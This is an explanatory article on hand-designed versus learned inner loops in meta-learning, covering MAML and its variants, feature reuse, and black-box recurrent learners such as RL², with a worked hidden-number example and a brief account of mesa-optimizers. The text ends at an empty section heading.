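# Hand-designed and learned inner loops in meta-learning

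## What are the inner and outer loops of a meta-learning system?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which training improves the way a system learns. An ordinary image classifier trains on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs until it can tell them apart, and it must be trained again to distinguish another pair of animals. A meta-learning system trains on many small tasks of the same kind so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the system to a single task using that task's data, and the outer loop adjusts the system across many tasks so that the inner loop works well.

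In some meta-learning systems, a person writes the inner loop, usually as a standard learning procedure with a few settings left for the outer loop to choose. In others, the outer loop produces the inner loop by training a network until it adapts to new tasks on its own, and researchers then have to work out what procedure the network runs. AI safety researchers are interested in learned inner loops because a procedure learned this way might optimize for an objective that nobody chose.

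### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To turn an input into an output, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Recurrent networks carry some activations forward from one input to the next, so their activations can hold information about earlier inputs.

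Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient: $w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate.

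A network thus has two places to keep what it has learned about a task, its weights and its activations.

### Tasks, support data and query data

Meta-learning starts from a task distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a collection of animal photographs with only ten images per species. Eight training images are too few to teach a standard classifier what a horse looks like. But telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, so one can split the collection into many small classification tasks and train across them. These shared skills include finding the animal, identifying its nose and ears, and recognizing its outline.

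The choice of task distribution matters because no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from this classic result. A learner can only be good relative to some range of tasks, and in meta-learning the task distribution sets that range.

Each task comes with two sets of examples, called support data and query data. The inner loop adapts on the support data, and the outer loop scores the adapted system on the query data, which the inner loop has not used. If the outer loop scored the system on the support data, a system that merely memorized its examples would do perfectly. For a similar reason, researchers hold back whole tasks and test the finished system on them. These tests can reveal that what the outer loop learned on its training tasks does not carry over to new ones.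 Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, call this failure meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its own actions generate its support data. The designer also has to decide whether rewards earned during adaptation count. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the outer objective as the total reward from some episode $K$ onwards. With $K = 0$, every episode counts, so any reward lost to exploration lowers the total from the start. With a larger $K$, rewards from earlier episodes don't count, which favors riskier exploration. The outer objective is usually performance after adaptation, but it can also include performance during adaptation.

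### The two nested problems

Put formally, one optimization problem sits inside another. With the symbols adjusted slightly, the version in Hospedales and colleagues' survey is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\Big[ L^{\text{outer}}_{T}\big(\phi_T(\theta),\, Q_T\big) \Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \phi_T(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L^{\text{inner}}_{T}\big(\phi,\, \theta,\, S_T\big).$$

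- $T$ is a task and $p(T)$ is the task distribution. $\mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}$ means the average over tasks from that distribution.
- $S_T$ and $Q_T$ are the support data and query data of task $T$.
- $\theta$ stands for the meta-parameters, the quantities that the outer loop trains, and $\theta^{*}$ for their best values.
- $\phi$ is the state that adapts to a task, and $\phi_T(\theta)$ is where it ends up after adapting to task $T$.
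- $L^{\text{inner}}$ is the inner objective and $L^{\text{outer}}$ the outer objective, both written as losses, so that lower is better.
- $\arg\min$ means "the value that makes what follows as small as possible".

The second line is the inner loop, which finds the state that does best on the support data, given the meta-parameters. The first line is the outer loop, which finds the meta-parameters whose resulting states do best on the query data, on average across tasks. Within a task, the inner loop uses the $\theta$ set by the outer loop and cannot change it.

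Two cautions apply to the formula. The inner $\arg\min$ is an idealization, since real inner loops usually take a few steps and stop well short of the minimum. And Hospedales and colleagues themselves grant that the nested picture is arguably accurate only for methods whose inner loop really is an optimization. In other methods a trained network reads the support data and produces the adapted state in one pass, with no inner loss to minimize. A more general second line covers both cases:

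$$\phi_T(\theta) = f_{\theta}(S_T).$$

Beck and colleagues define the inner loop as any procedure $f_\theta$ that depends on the meta-parameters $\theta$ and turns support data into an adapted state $\phi$. In some of the methods they survey, $\phi$ is a set of weights, and in others it is the activations of a recurrent network.

What separates this from ordinary training on a mixture of tasks is the point at which the outer loop takes its score. *LARC* (2026), a paper on trainable connections for otherwise frozen networks, sets the two options side by side:

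$$J_{\text{static}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q}(\theta)\big], \qquad J_{\text{adapted}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q}\big(U^{2}(\theta, S)\big)\big].$$

$L_Q$ is the loss on the query data, and $U^2(\theta, S)$ is the result of taking two gradient-descent steps from $\theta$ on the support data. Training on $J_{\text{static}}$ rewards a system for already performing well, while training on $J_{\text{adapted}}$ rewards it for performing well after the two steps. Its performance before those steps does not directly affect $J_{\text{adapted}}$.

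The outer loop of a meta-learning system is usually the slow process that spans many tasks, and the inner loop is the fast process within one task, but usage varies. *When Context Sticks* (2026) applies the terms to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It calls gradient-based training the outer loop and adaptation to the prompt, which happens without changing the weights, the inner loop. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) swap the labels, so that the pretrained model is the inner loop and the examples in the prompt guide the outer loop.

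### A small example: guessing a hidden number

Suppose each task has a hidden number $z$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The learner must estimate $z$ from three readings, each equal to $z$ plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In one task, the three readings average 4. The readings are the support data, $z$ serves as the query data, and the outer objective is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over tasks.

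Binz and colleagues use almost the same problem, with a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species and wants to predict the length of the next one. The biologist knows from other species what lengths are normal.

Answering 4 would ignore the fact that most hidden numbers lie near 2, and answering 2 would ignore the readings. The best answer weighs the two by how precise they are, where precision means one divided by the variance. The background distribution has variance 1 and so precision 1. Averaging three independent readings cuts the noise variance to 1/3, so their average has precision 3. The standard formula for this case, as MIT OpenCourseWare gives it in its statistics slides, is a weighted average:

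$$\hat{z} = \frac{1 \times 2 + 3 \times 4}{1 + 3} = \frac{14}{4} = 3.5.$$

The uncertainty that remains has variance $1/(1+3) = 1/4$.

It is worth checking that 3.5 really is the best estimate. Consider every rule of the form "start at 2 and move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the average reading". The estimate misses $z$ for two reasons: it moves too little when $z$ is far from 2, and it moves partly in response to noise. The average squared error over tasks adds up these two contributions:

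$$(1-w)^2 \times 1 + w^2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With $w = 0$ the rule always gives 2, and the error is 1. With $w = 1$ it uses only the readings, and the error is 1/3. The error is smallest at $w = 3/4$, where it is 1/4 and the rule gives 3.5, three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. Because all the distributions here are normal, no more complicated rule can improve on this one.

"Best" means best on average over the task distribution, even if another guess is closer in a particular task, as 4 would be if the hidden number were 4.2. Binz and colleagues rely on a similar theorem. In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison proved that when learners are scored by the log-probability they assign to the next observation, no prediction method beats Bayesian inference on average across tasks. An outer loop that trains on this score therefore pushes a learner towards the Bayesian answer, however the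 learner works internally.

The three readings don't contain the 2 or the three-quarters. Both are facts about the whole family of tasks, so the learner has to store them in its meta-parameters. An outer loop that scored the system before adaptation, as $J_{\text{static}}$ does, could train the 2 but not how far to move, because the score wouldn't depend on the size of the move.

### Three parts of an inner loop

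Every inner loop has a state and an update rule that changes the state in response to new data. It may also have an objective, a quantity that the updates serve to improve. A person may write any of these parts, or training may produce it.

One inner loop that a person might write for the hidden-number task applies gradient descent to the squared distance between its guess and the readings. Its state is the current guess, its update rule is the gradient step, and its objective is the squared distance, which is smallest when the guess is 4. With enough steps, the guess therefore settles at 4 instead of the target, 3.5.

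The other inner loop stores its guess and a count of the readings so far. The guess starts at 2, then moves halfway to the first reading, a third of the way to the second and a quarter of the way to the third. If the readings are 3, 4 and 5, the guess goes from 2 to 2.5, then 3, then 3.5. This loop has a state and an update rule but no objective, because nothing in it measures how good a guess is or compares guesses. Somebody chose the rule because it scores well, but the loop does not use that score when it runs.

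Training can learn any part of the inner loop, or a piece of one. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) divides the meta-parameters similarly, into those that control the optimizer, such as a learning rate, and those that shape the loss, such as each task's weight. In MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), a person writes the update rule and the objective, and the outer loop trains the initial weights for adaptation. In RL², a method for reinforcement learning, the state is the activations of a recurrent network, and training produces the update rule along with everything else that the weights encode. The line between designed and learned parts is not always clear, since a person still chooses the network's architecture, which limits the update rules that training can find.

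Research on language-model architectures uses a similar breakdown. *ATLAS* (2025) describes models by their memory architecture, their internal objective and the algorithm that updates the memory. It builds on *It's All Connected* (2025), a Google Research paper that also lists a fourth choice, the mechanism for forgetting. Both frameworks give every model an internal objective because they treat a network's memory as the solution to a small fitting problem. This is a productive way to design architectures, but it is an open question whether a network produced by training has an internal objective, so the breakdown should allow for the possibility that it may have none.

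### Optimizers, base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the vocabulary for asking about objectives inside trained systems. It defines an **optimizer** as a system that internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and picked the cap.

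A **base optimizer** searches through algorithms using a criterion called the **base objective**. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which searches over a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues use the neutral term "learned algorithm" for whatever it finds. If the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is a **mesa-optimizer**, and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its **mesa-objective**. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training and may differ from the base objective in situations that training did not cover.

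A **meta-optimizer** is a system whose task is to produce a base optimizer, for example one that tunes another system's gradient descent. A mesa-optimizer, by contrast, can arise on any task for which search is a good method. *Meta* is Greek for above, and Hubinger and colleagues use *mesa* to mean below.

These terms do not correspond exactly to inner and outer loops, and researchers disagree about which meta-learning systems contain a mesa-optimizer. An inner loop can adapt without searching, or it may run a search that a person wrote. Outputs alone are also not enough to identify an optimizer. For example, two systems could both answer 3.5 whenever three readings average 4. One could compare candidate guesses against a stored objective, while the other could move a fixed fraction of the way at each reading. Only the system that compares candidates would be an optimizer.

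## How does MAML's hand-designed inner loop work?

MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and its outer loop trains only the weights from which that descent starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the method in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) and called it model-agnostic because it works with any model that gradient descent can train. It adds no weights to the network and needs no special architecture.

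### One round of training

Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of tasks and give each one its own copy of the starting weights $\theta$.
2. Take one or a few gradient-descent steps on each copy, using the loss on that task's support data.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on its query data.
4. Work out how the query losses would change if the starting weights changed, and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers their sum. Then discard the copies.

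With a single inner step, the two updates are

$$\phi_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_T}(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\, \nabla_{\theta} \sum_{T} L_{Q_T}(\phi_T).$$

Here $L_{S_T}$ and $L_{Q_T}$ are the losses on the support and query data of task $T$, $\alpha$ is the inner step size and $\beta$ is the outer step size. In the basic method a person chooses both step sizes. The query loss depends on the adapted weights $\phi_T$, but the outer loop takes its gradient $\nabla_\theta$ with respect to the initial weights $\theta$, so it has to differentiate through the inner step. After training, the system adapts to a new task by running only the inner update.

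Sine waves make a good first test. Each task is a wave with its own height and phase, and the network has to predict the whole curve from a few points. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) explain why ordinary training on the mixture of tasks is useless here. If the phases cover the full cycle, the waves average to zero everywhere, so the network with the lowest average loss outputs zero for every input. A network with MAML's starting weights also outputs roughly zero, but some gradient steps on ten points bring it close to the right curve. In Finn and colleagues' version, the adapted network could even predict a half of the curve where it had no points, so the starting weights must have encoded something about the shape of sine waves.

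### The hidden-number task in one step

The same procedure solves the hidden-number task, where the numbers average 2, the three readings average 4 and the best estimate is 3.5. Let the model be a single weight, its guess $\phi$, and let the inner loss be half the mean squared error against the readings $x_1, x_2, x_3$, whose average is $\bar{x}$:

$$L_S(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} (\phi - x_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L_S(\phi) = \phi - \bar{x}.$$

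One step of size 0.75 from a start of 2 gives

$$2 - 0.75 \times (2 - 4) = 3.5.$$

This is the Bayesian answer, even though the inner loss is lowest at 4.

To see why outer training arrives at a start of 2, take any start $\theta$ and any step size $\alpha$. The adapted guess is $(1-\alpha)\theta + \alpha\bar{x}$, and its average squared error over tasks is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 \big[\,1 + (\theta - 2)^2\,\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\alpha^2.$$

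The start appears only in $(\theta-2)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta = 2$, so the outer loop trains the start to 2 for any fixed step size except 1. A step of size 1 lands on the average reading from anywhere, so the start has no effect. Even with the start at 2, a badly chosen step size reduces accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the error is 1/3, no better than answering with the average reading.

If the outer loop also trains the step size, the step size settles at $\alpha = 0.75$, the best fraction to move from a start of 2. The start and the step size depend on each other during training. From a poor start of 0, the best step size is 15/16, because a learner that starts in the wrong place should rely more on its readings. As the start approaches 2, the best step size shrinks towards 0.75.

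The match with Bayesian inference extends beyond this example. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed that in linear regression with squared error, a few gradient steps from $\theta$ give exactly the most probable parameters under a normal prior centered on $\theta$. The prior's width depends partly on the step size and the number of steps. In the hidden-number task, one step of size 0.75 corresponds to a prior variance of 1, the true value, while a step of 0.5 corresponds to a variance of 1/3, which treats the hidden numbers as closer together than they are. The correspondence is looser for deep networks. Their adapted weights still balance fitting the support data against staying near $\theta$, but nobody can write down the implied prior.

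### The second-derivative term

Changing the start has two effects on where a gradient step ends. It moves the end point directly, and it also changes the gradient that determines the step. The chain rule captures both:

$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\phi_T) = (I - \alpha H)\, \nabla L_Q(\phi_T).$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which accounts for the direct effect. $H$ is the Hessian of the support loss at $\theta$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights change. Grefenstette and colleagues list this matrix's existence as a condition for MAML to work. In the hidden-number task $H = 1$, so the factor is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, and moving the start by one unit moves the adapted guess by a quarter of a unit.

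A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but a program never has to write it out. It needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which standard software computes with an extra backward pass through the network. The trouble is that every inner step adds another factor. With $K$ steps, and $H_k$ for the Hessian at step $k$, the outer gradient is

$$(I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\, \nabla L_Q(\phi_K),$$

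so computing time and memory both grow in proportion to $K$. This is the main reason why people use MAML with a handful of inner steps and not with thousands.

In *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026) propose an approximation that takes less computation. An older shortcut keeps only the factors for the last few inner steps. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply out the whole product and drop the terms with high powers of the step size $\alpha$, which are small when $\alpha$ is small.

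In a one-weight example with $H = 1$, five steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the exact factor is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Keeping only the last two steps gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while keeping terms up to $\alpha^2$ gives $1 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the error of their approximation shrinks faster than exponentially as they keep more terms. Many of the products can run in parallel, so the added accuracy takes only a little more computing.

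### What first-order versions drop

First-order MAML, or FOMAML, replaces the factor $(I - \alpha H)$ with the identity. The outer loop still computes the query gradient at the adapted weights, but applies it to the start as if the inner step had been a fixed shift. In the hidden-number task, this makes each outer update four times as large but doesn't change its direction, so the start still settles at 2. In a real network, $H$ differs from one direction to another, so dropping the factor changes the update's direction as well as its size.

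Dropping the second derivatives hardly changed accuracy in the original experiments. On MiniImageNet, a standard benchmark, a network uses one or five labeled examples per class to learn to tell apart five classes of photographs it has not seen before. With one example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.7% accuracy for full MAML and 48.1% for the first-order version. With five, the figures were 63.1% and 63.2%. The first-order version also sped up the network computation by about a third. As a partial explanation for the similar accuracy, they suggest that networks with ReLU units are close to linear over short distances, so many second derivatives are near zero.

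Nichol and colleagues supply another reason, and also a still simpler method, Reptile. It takes several gradient steps on a task and then moves the start part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \epsilon(\phi_T - \theta).$$

Reptile needs no separate query data. With one inner step, it amounts to ordinary training on the mixture of tasks, which would fail on sine waves, but with more steps it becomes a different procedure. For small step sizes, Nichol and colleagues expand each method's average outer update into two main parts. One lowers the loss before adaptation. The other makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other. With two batches per task, the weight of the second part relative to the first is $2\alpha$ in MAML, $\alpha$ in FOMAML and $\alpha/2$ in Reptile.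 FOMAML therefore keeps half of the effect that makes adaptation fast. Taking the query gradient after the inner step, rather than before it, already brings in some information about curvature.

First-order MAML is still used. *TMAML* (2026), for instance, applies it to "cold-start" forecasting, where a model must predict a new time series from very little history.

### The reinforcement-learning version

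In reinforcement learning the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a network that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and the loss is minus the expected total reward. The system usually can't differentiate the reward directly, because it doesn't know how the environment will respond to its actions. MAML therefore uses a policy gradient, an estimate that comes from trying actions and observing the reward. In its simplest form the inner step is

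$$\phi_T = \theta + \alpha \cdot \text{average over episodes of } \Big[ R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode and $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$. The step makes actions from high-reward episodes more probable. The adapted policy then runs fresh episodes, and their reward is the outer score.

In reinforcement learning, the starting weights are the starting point for adaptation and also define the policy that gathers experience for the first inner step. Each further step needs new episodes from the latest policy, so adaptation requires experience as well as computing time.

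Finn and colleagues tested this version on a point that had to reach an unknown goal on a plane. They also tested it on two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. On the robot tasks, policies initialized with MAML did well after two or three gradient steps. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random weights, possibly because a policy that compromises between running forwards and backwards is a bad starting point for learning either.

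### What the outer loop still controls

Humans design MAML's update rule and inner loss, but the outer loop sets all the starting weights. This gives the outer loop a lot of influence in a deep network, because the starting weights determine the gradient's direction and which functions the network can reach in a few steps. A universality theorem implies that, in a deep enough network, suitable starting weights can make a gradient step imitate any learning procedure. Variants of MAML also let the outer loop modify the gradient step.

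| Method | Inner update | What the outer loop trains |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | $\phi - \alpha \nabla L_S(\phi)$ | Starting weights |
| Meta-SGD | $\phi - \boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \nabla L_S(\phi)$ | Starting weights and a step size for each weight |
| Meta-Curvature | $\phi - \alpha B\, \nabla L_S(\phi)$ | Starting weights and a matrix $B$ |
| WarpGrad | $\phi - \alpha P(\phi)\, \nabla L_S(\phi)$ | Extra layers that produce $P$, and optionally the starting weights |

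*Meta-SGD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives every weight its own trained step size and multiplies the step sizes by the gradient entry by entry (written $\circ$). The weights therefore usually move in a different direction from the gradient. With one inner step, the outer loop raises a weight's step size when the support and query gradients for that weight have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs differ. The formula allows negative step sizes, which would move their weights uphill on the support loss.

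On sine waves with five examples, Meta-SGD had an average error of 0.90, compared with 1.13 for MAML. On MiniImageNet with one example per class, Meta-SGD reached 50.5% accuracy in one step, while MAML reached 44.4% in one step and 48.7% with more steps. The margins of error for 50.5% and 48.7% overlap, so the clearest gain is in one-step performance.

The trained step sizes seem to suit the amount of data used in training. In the hidden-number task, the best step size for $n$ readings is $n/(n+1)$, so one trained on three readings would be too small for ten. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In their tests on sine waves with 20 examples each, Meta-SGD had an error of 0.31 when trained on 20 examples per task and 0.50 when trained on five.

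Second derivatives may matter less once the inner loop can take more steps. In *Adapting to High Dimensional Concept Space with Metalearning*, Gupta (2025) trained Meta-SGD to learn logical rules over binary features from ten labeled examples. Meta-SGD handled deeply nested rules well, but every method's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 features. Second-order training did best with 8 features, while first-order training with ten inner steps did best with 16 or 32. Gupta nonetheless claims in the abstract and conclusion that second-order methods have an advantage on the harder, many-featured concepts. That doesn't fit the learning curves, so the role of second derivatives is unsettled. The benefit of extra steps is clearer, since going from one step to ten improved results by 5–8% on simple concepts and by 15–20% on complex ones.

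A preconditioner multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so unlike separate step sizes, it can make weights move together. In *Meta-Curvature*, Park and Oliva (2019) train such a matrix in a compact form. In *Meta-Learning with Warped Gradient Descent*, Flennerhag, Rusu and colleagues (2019) place extra "warp" layers between the ordinary layers of the network. The inner loop leaves the warp layers fixed, but they change the direction of the gradients that pass through them to the other weights.

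An invertible preconditioner does not change where the gradient is zero. But it can still influence which solution the learner ends up near, because a large network can usually fit a few examples in many ways and a short inner loop stops before it has finished fitting them. Flennerhag and colleagues use this deliberately, letting the loss that trains the warp layers differ in any way from the loss that the inner loop descends. In one experiment, the outer loss covered earlier tasks as well as the current one, to train an update that avoids overwriting old skills. The inner loss had no term for the earlier tasks, so it showed only part of what the updates were trained to do. This method leaves the inner loss itself unchanged, while other methods train it too.

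### How much of the network adapts?

MAML's inner loop may change the network substantially for each new task, or the initial weights may already provide features that suit every task, so that the inner loop only has to connect them to the right labels. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these two explanations in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by training networks with MAML in the usual way, then preventing some layers from adapting at test time. The networks had four convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and a final layer, the head, which uses those features to choose a class. The head always has to adapt because the assignment of classes to outputs changes from task to task. For example, the first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

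On MiniImageNet with one example per class, accuracy was 46.9% when every layer adapted and 46.3% when only the head did. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.1% and 61.0%. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

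ANIL, short for "Almost No Inner Loop", removes the inner loop from everything except the head, in training as well as at test time. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same two tests, did slightly better than MAML on handwritten characters, and matched or beat it on three reinforcement-learning tasks. It also ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time. A further version drops the head at test time and labels each new image by its similarity to the support images. It scored 48.0% and 62.2% with no gradient steps at test time.

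The inner loop still matters, since networks trained without an adapting head had much worse features. Raghu and colleagues trained a network on all the tasks at once, with no inner loop and no task-specific head, and then tested it by similarity. With one example per class, it scored 26.5%, below the 32.9% of an untrained network. On these benchmarks the inner loop seems to matter mostly during training, when adapting the head for each task pushes the other layers towards features that transfer. The drop of about two points with five examples also suggests that the lower layers contribute a little when there is more data.

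In some models, training MAML with the same inner step size it will use on new tasks is not optimal. In *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, Bernacchia (2021) calculated MAML's test error as a function of the inner step size, for linear regression and for some nonlinear models with more parameters than data. In these models, the best step size for adapting to a new task is positive, but the best one for training is always negative, which means stepping uphill on the support loss.

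It is less clear how far feature reuse extends beyond these settings. Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly studied two image benchmarks, where the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, which reverses ANIL's design by adapting the lower layers in the inner loop and leaving the head fixed, beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset. This makes sense, since features that fit one kind of image may need to change for another. Some researchers have removed the inner loop altogether. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) adapts a reinforcement-learning policy by giving it a description of the task in words, which adjusts the network's parameters without any gradient steps.

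The newest evidence suggests that the MAML start can also organize the changes that adaptation makes. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) gave transformers, the architecture behind language models, tasks that each required producing sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". After one gradient step on 100 example sequences, networks with a MAML start averaged 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the intended sequences, while networks with random starts scored 0.062 after five steps.

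Tenenbaum and McCoy then took the weights adapted to the pair (1, 5), added those adapted to (2, 6) and subtracted those adapted to (2, 5). The resulting network produced the pair (1, 6), which it had never trained on. If the inner step is plain gradient descent from a shared start, sums like this work when each task's gradient splits into a part for the first number and a part for the second. The outer loop would then have found a start from which the network can learn the two numbers almost independently. Networks that had learned the same domain through ordinary pretraining showed this structure much less reliably.

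## How does a black-box learner adapt while its weights stay fixed?

A black-box learner uses the same weights for every task and stores what it has learned in its activations, whereas MAML changes a copy of its weights for each task. The black-box learner's weights determine how each new piece of data changes the activations, so the outer loop trains the update rule by training the weights.

### Learning from the previous answer

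Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell stated the basic idea in the title of their 1990 paper, *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Conwell trained such networks with ordinary gradient descent. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the setup. At each step the network receives an input $x$ and the correct answer to the previous step, and must predict the $y$ that matches $x$. All the examples in a sequence come from one function, but the function changes from one sequence to the next, so the weights can't store it. The network has to infer the function from the examples so far and hold the result in its activations.

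Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) point out in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* that any recurrent network can be seen as a learning algorithm, though with random weights it is a very poor one. Gradient descent on the weights improves the algorithm. Of the architectures they tried, only the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells, fully succeeded. It learned a new Boolean function of two inputs from about ten examples and a new quadratic function from about 35.

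The memory cells gave some clues about how the network adapted. For the sixteen Boolean functions, four units held a binary code for the current function. For a family of functions with three parameters, the cells held three continuous values. The network for quadratics also produced a signal roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Younger and colleagues think this signal gave early errors more influence.

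### The hidden-number task with a count and a sum

The hidden-number task needs even less memory. Suppose a recurrent network keeps two activations, a count $n$ of the readings so far and their sum $s$. Each reading $x$ adds 1 to the count and $x$ to the sum, and the network outputs

$$\hat{z} = \frac{2 + s}{1 + n}.$$

With readings of 3, 4 and 5, it goes through these states:

| Latest reading | Count | Sum | Output |
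|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2/1 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 9/3 = 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 14/4 = 3.5 |

The final output equals both MAML's answer and the Bayesian one. The 2 and the 1 in the formula are meta-parameters, and together they have the same effect as an imaginary first reading of 2. To keep a running sum, a memory cell must carry its old value forward unchanged, which requires a recurrent weight of 1. Younger and colleagues identified this property as one reason for the LSTM's success. The division is a smooth function of two numbers, so a small network can approximate it.

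The network's outputs match those of the earlier rule that moved its guess halfway to the first reading, a third of the way to the second, and so on. Like that rule, the network represents no loss or gradient. It only counts and adds, though its outputs can be described as gradient descent on squared error with a shrinking step size. A later section discusses whether conditioning on data in this way should count as optimization.

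Storing the number of readings also lets the network give their average more weight as readings are added, which a fixed step size can't do. If ten readings average 4, the network outputs the best estimate, $(2+40)/(1+10) \approx 3.82$, while MAML's step of 0.75 still gives 3.5.

The outer loop has to train the network to use the count, though. If every training task has three readings and only the final estimate is scored, the rule $(2+s)/4$ does just as well without counting. On ten readings that average 4, it would give 10.5. Scoring the estimate after every reading, as Hochreiter and his co-authors did with their predictions, rules out this shortcut for the sequence lengths used in training. The outer objective doesn't require the network to keep counting correctly on longer sequences.

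Statisticians call the count and the sum sufficient statistics because together they contain all the information in the readings about the hidden number. According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), the memory of a near-optimal black-box learner represents the sufficient statistics for predicting what comes next. This describes an ideal end point of training, where the learner's answers would also be Bayesian. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that trained networks came close to this ideal in experiments on prediction and bandit tasks.

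### One trial of RL²

In reinforcement learning, the network isn't given the correct answer, so it has to learn from its own actions and their rewards. Two groups developed methods for this at almost the same time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) named their method RL² for its two levels, a "fast" reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs inside a network and a "slow" one that trains the network. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning.

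RL² works in trials. A trial is a fixed number of episodes in the same task, such as two attempts at one maze.

1. At the start of a trial, the system draws a new task and resets the network's hidden state, the activations that carry over from step to step.
2. At each time step the network receives the current situation, its previous action, the reward that followed and a termination flag, which equals 1 if an episode has just ended. It combines these inputs with its hidden state to produce a new hidden state and a probability for each action, and then samples an action.
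3. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting situation. The hidden state stays as it is, so whatever the network found out in the first episode is available in the second.
4. When the trial ends, the system discards the hidden state.
5. After a batch of trials, the outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward over a whole trial.

The extra inputs give the network the information an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their version, its performance on bandit problems fell to chance. The termination flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an ordinary move.

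Exploration is worthwhile because the outer loop scores the whole trial. If it scored each episode separately, looking around a maze to do better on the next attempt would earn nothing. Since the best behavior differs from task to task, no fixed sequence of actions can score well on all of them, so the network has to adapt its behavior to what it observes. It can do so after every time step, while standard MAML collects full episodes before taking a gradient step.

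### How well the learned procedures perform

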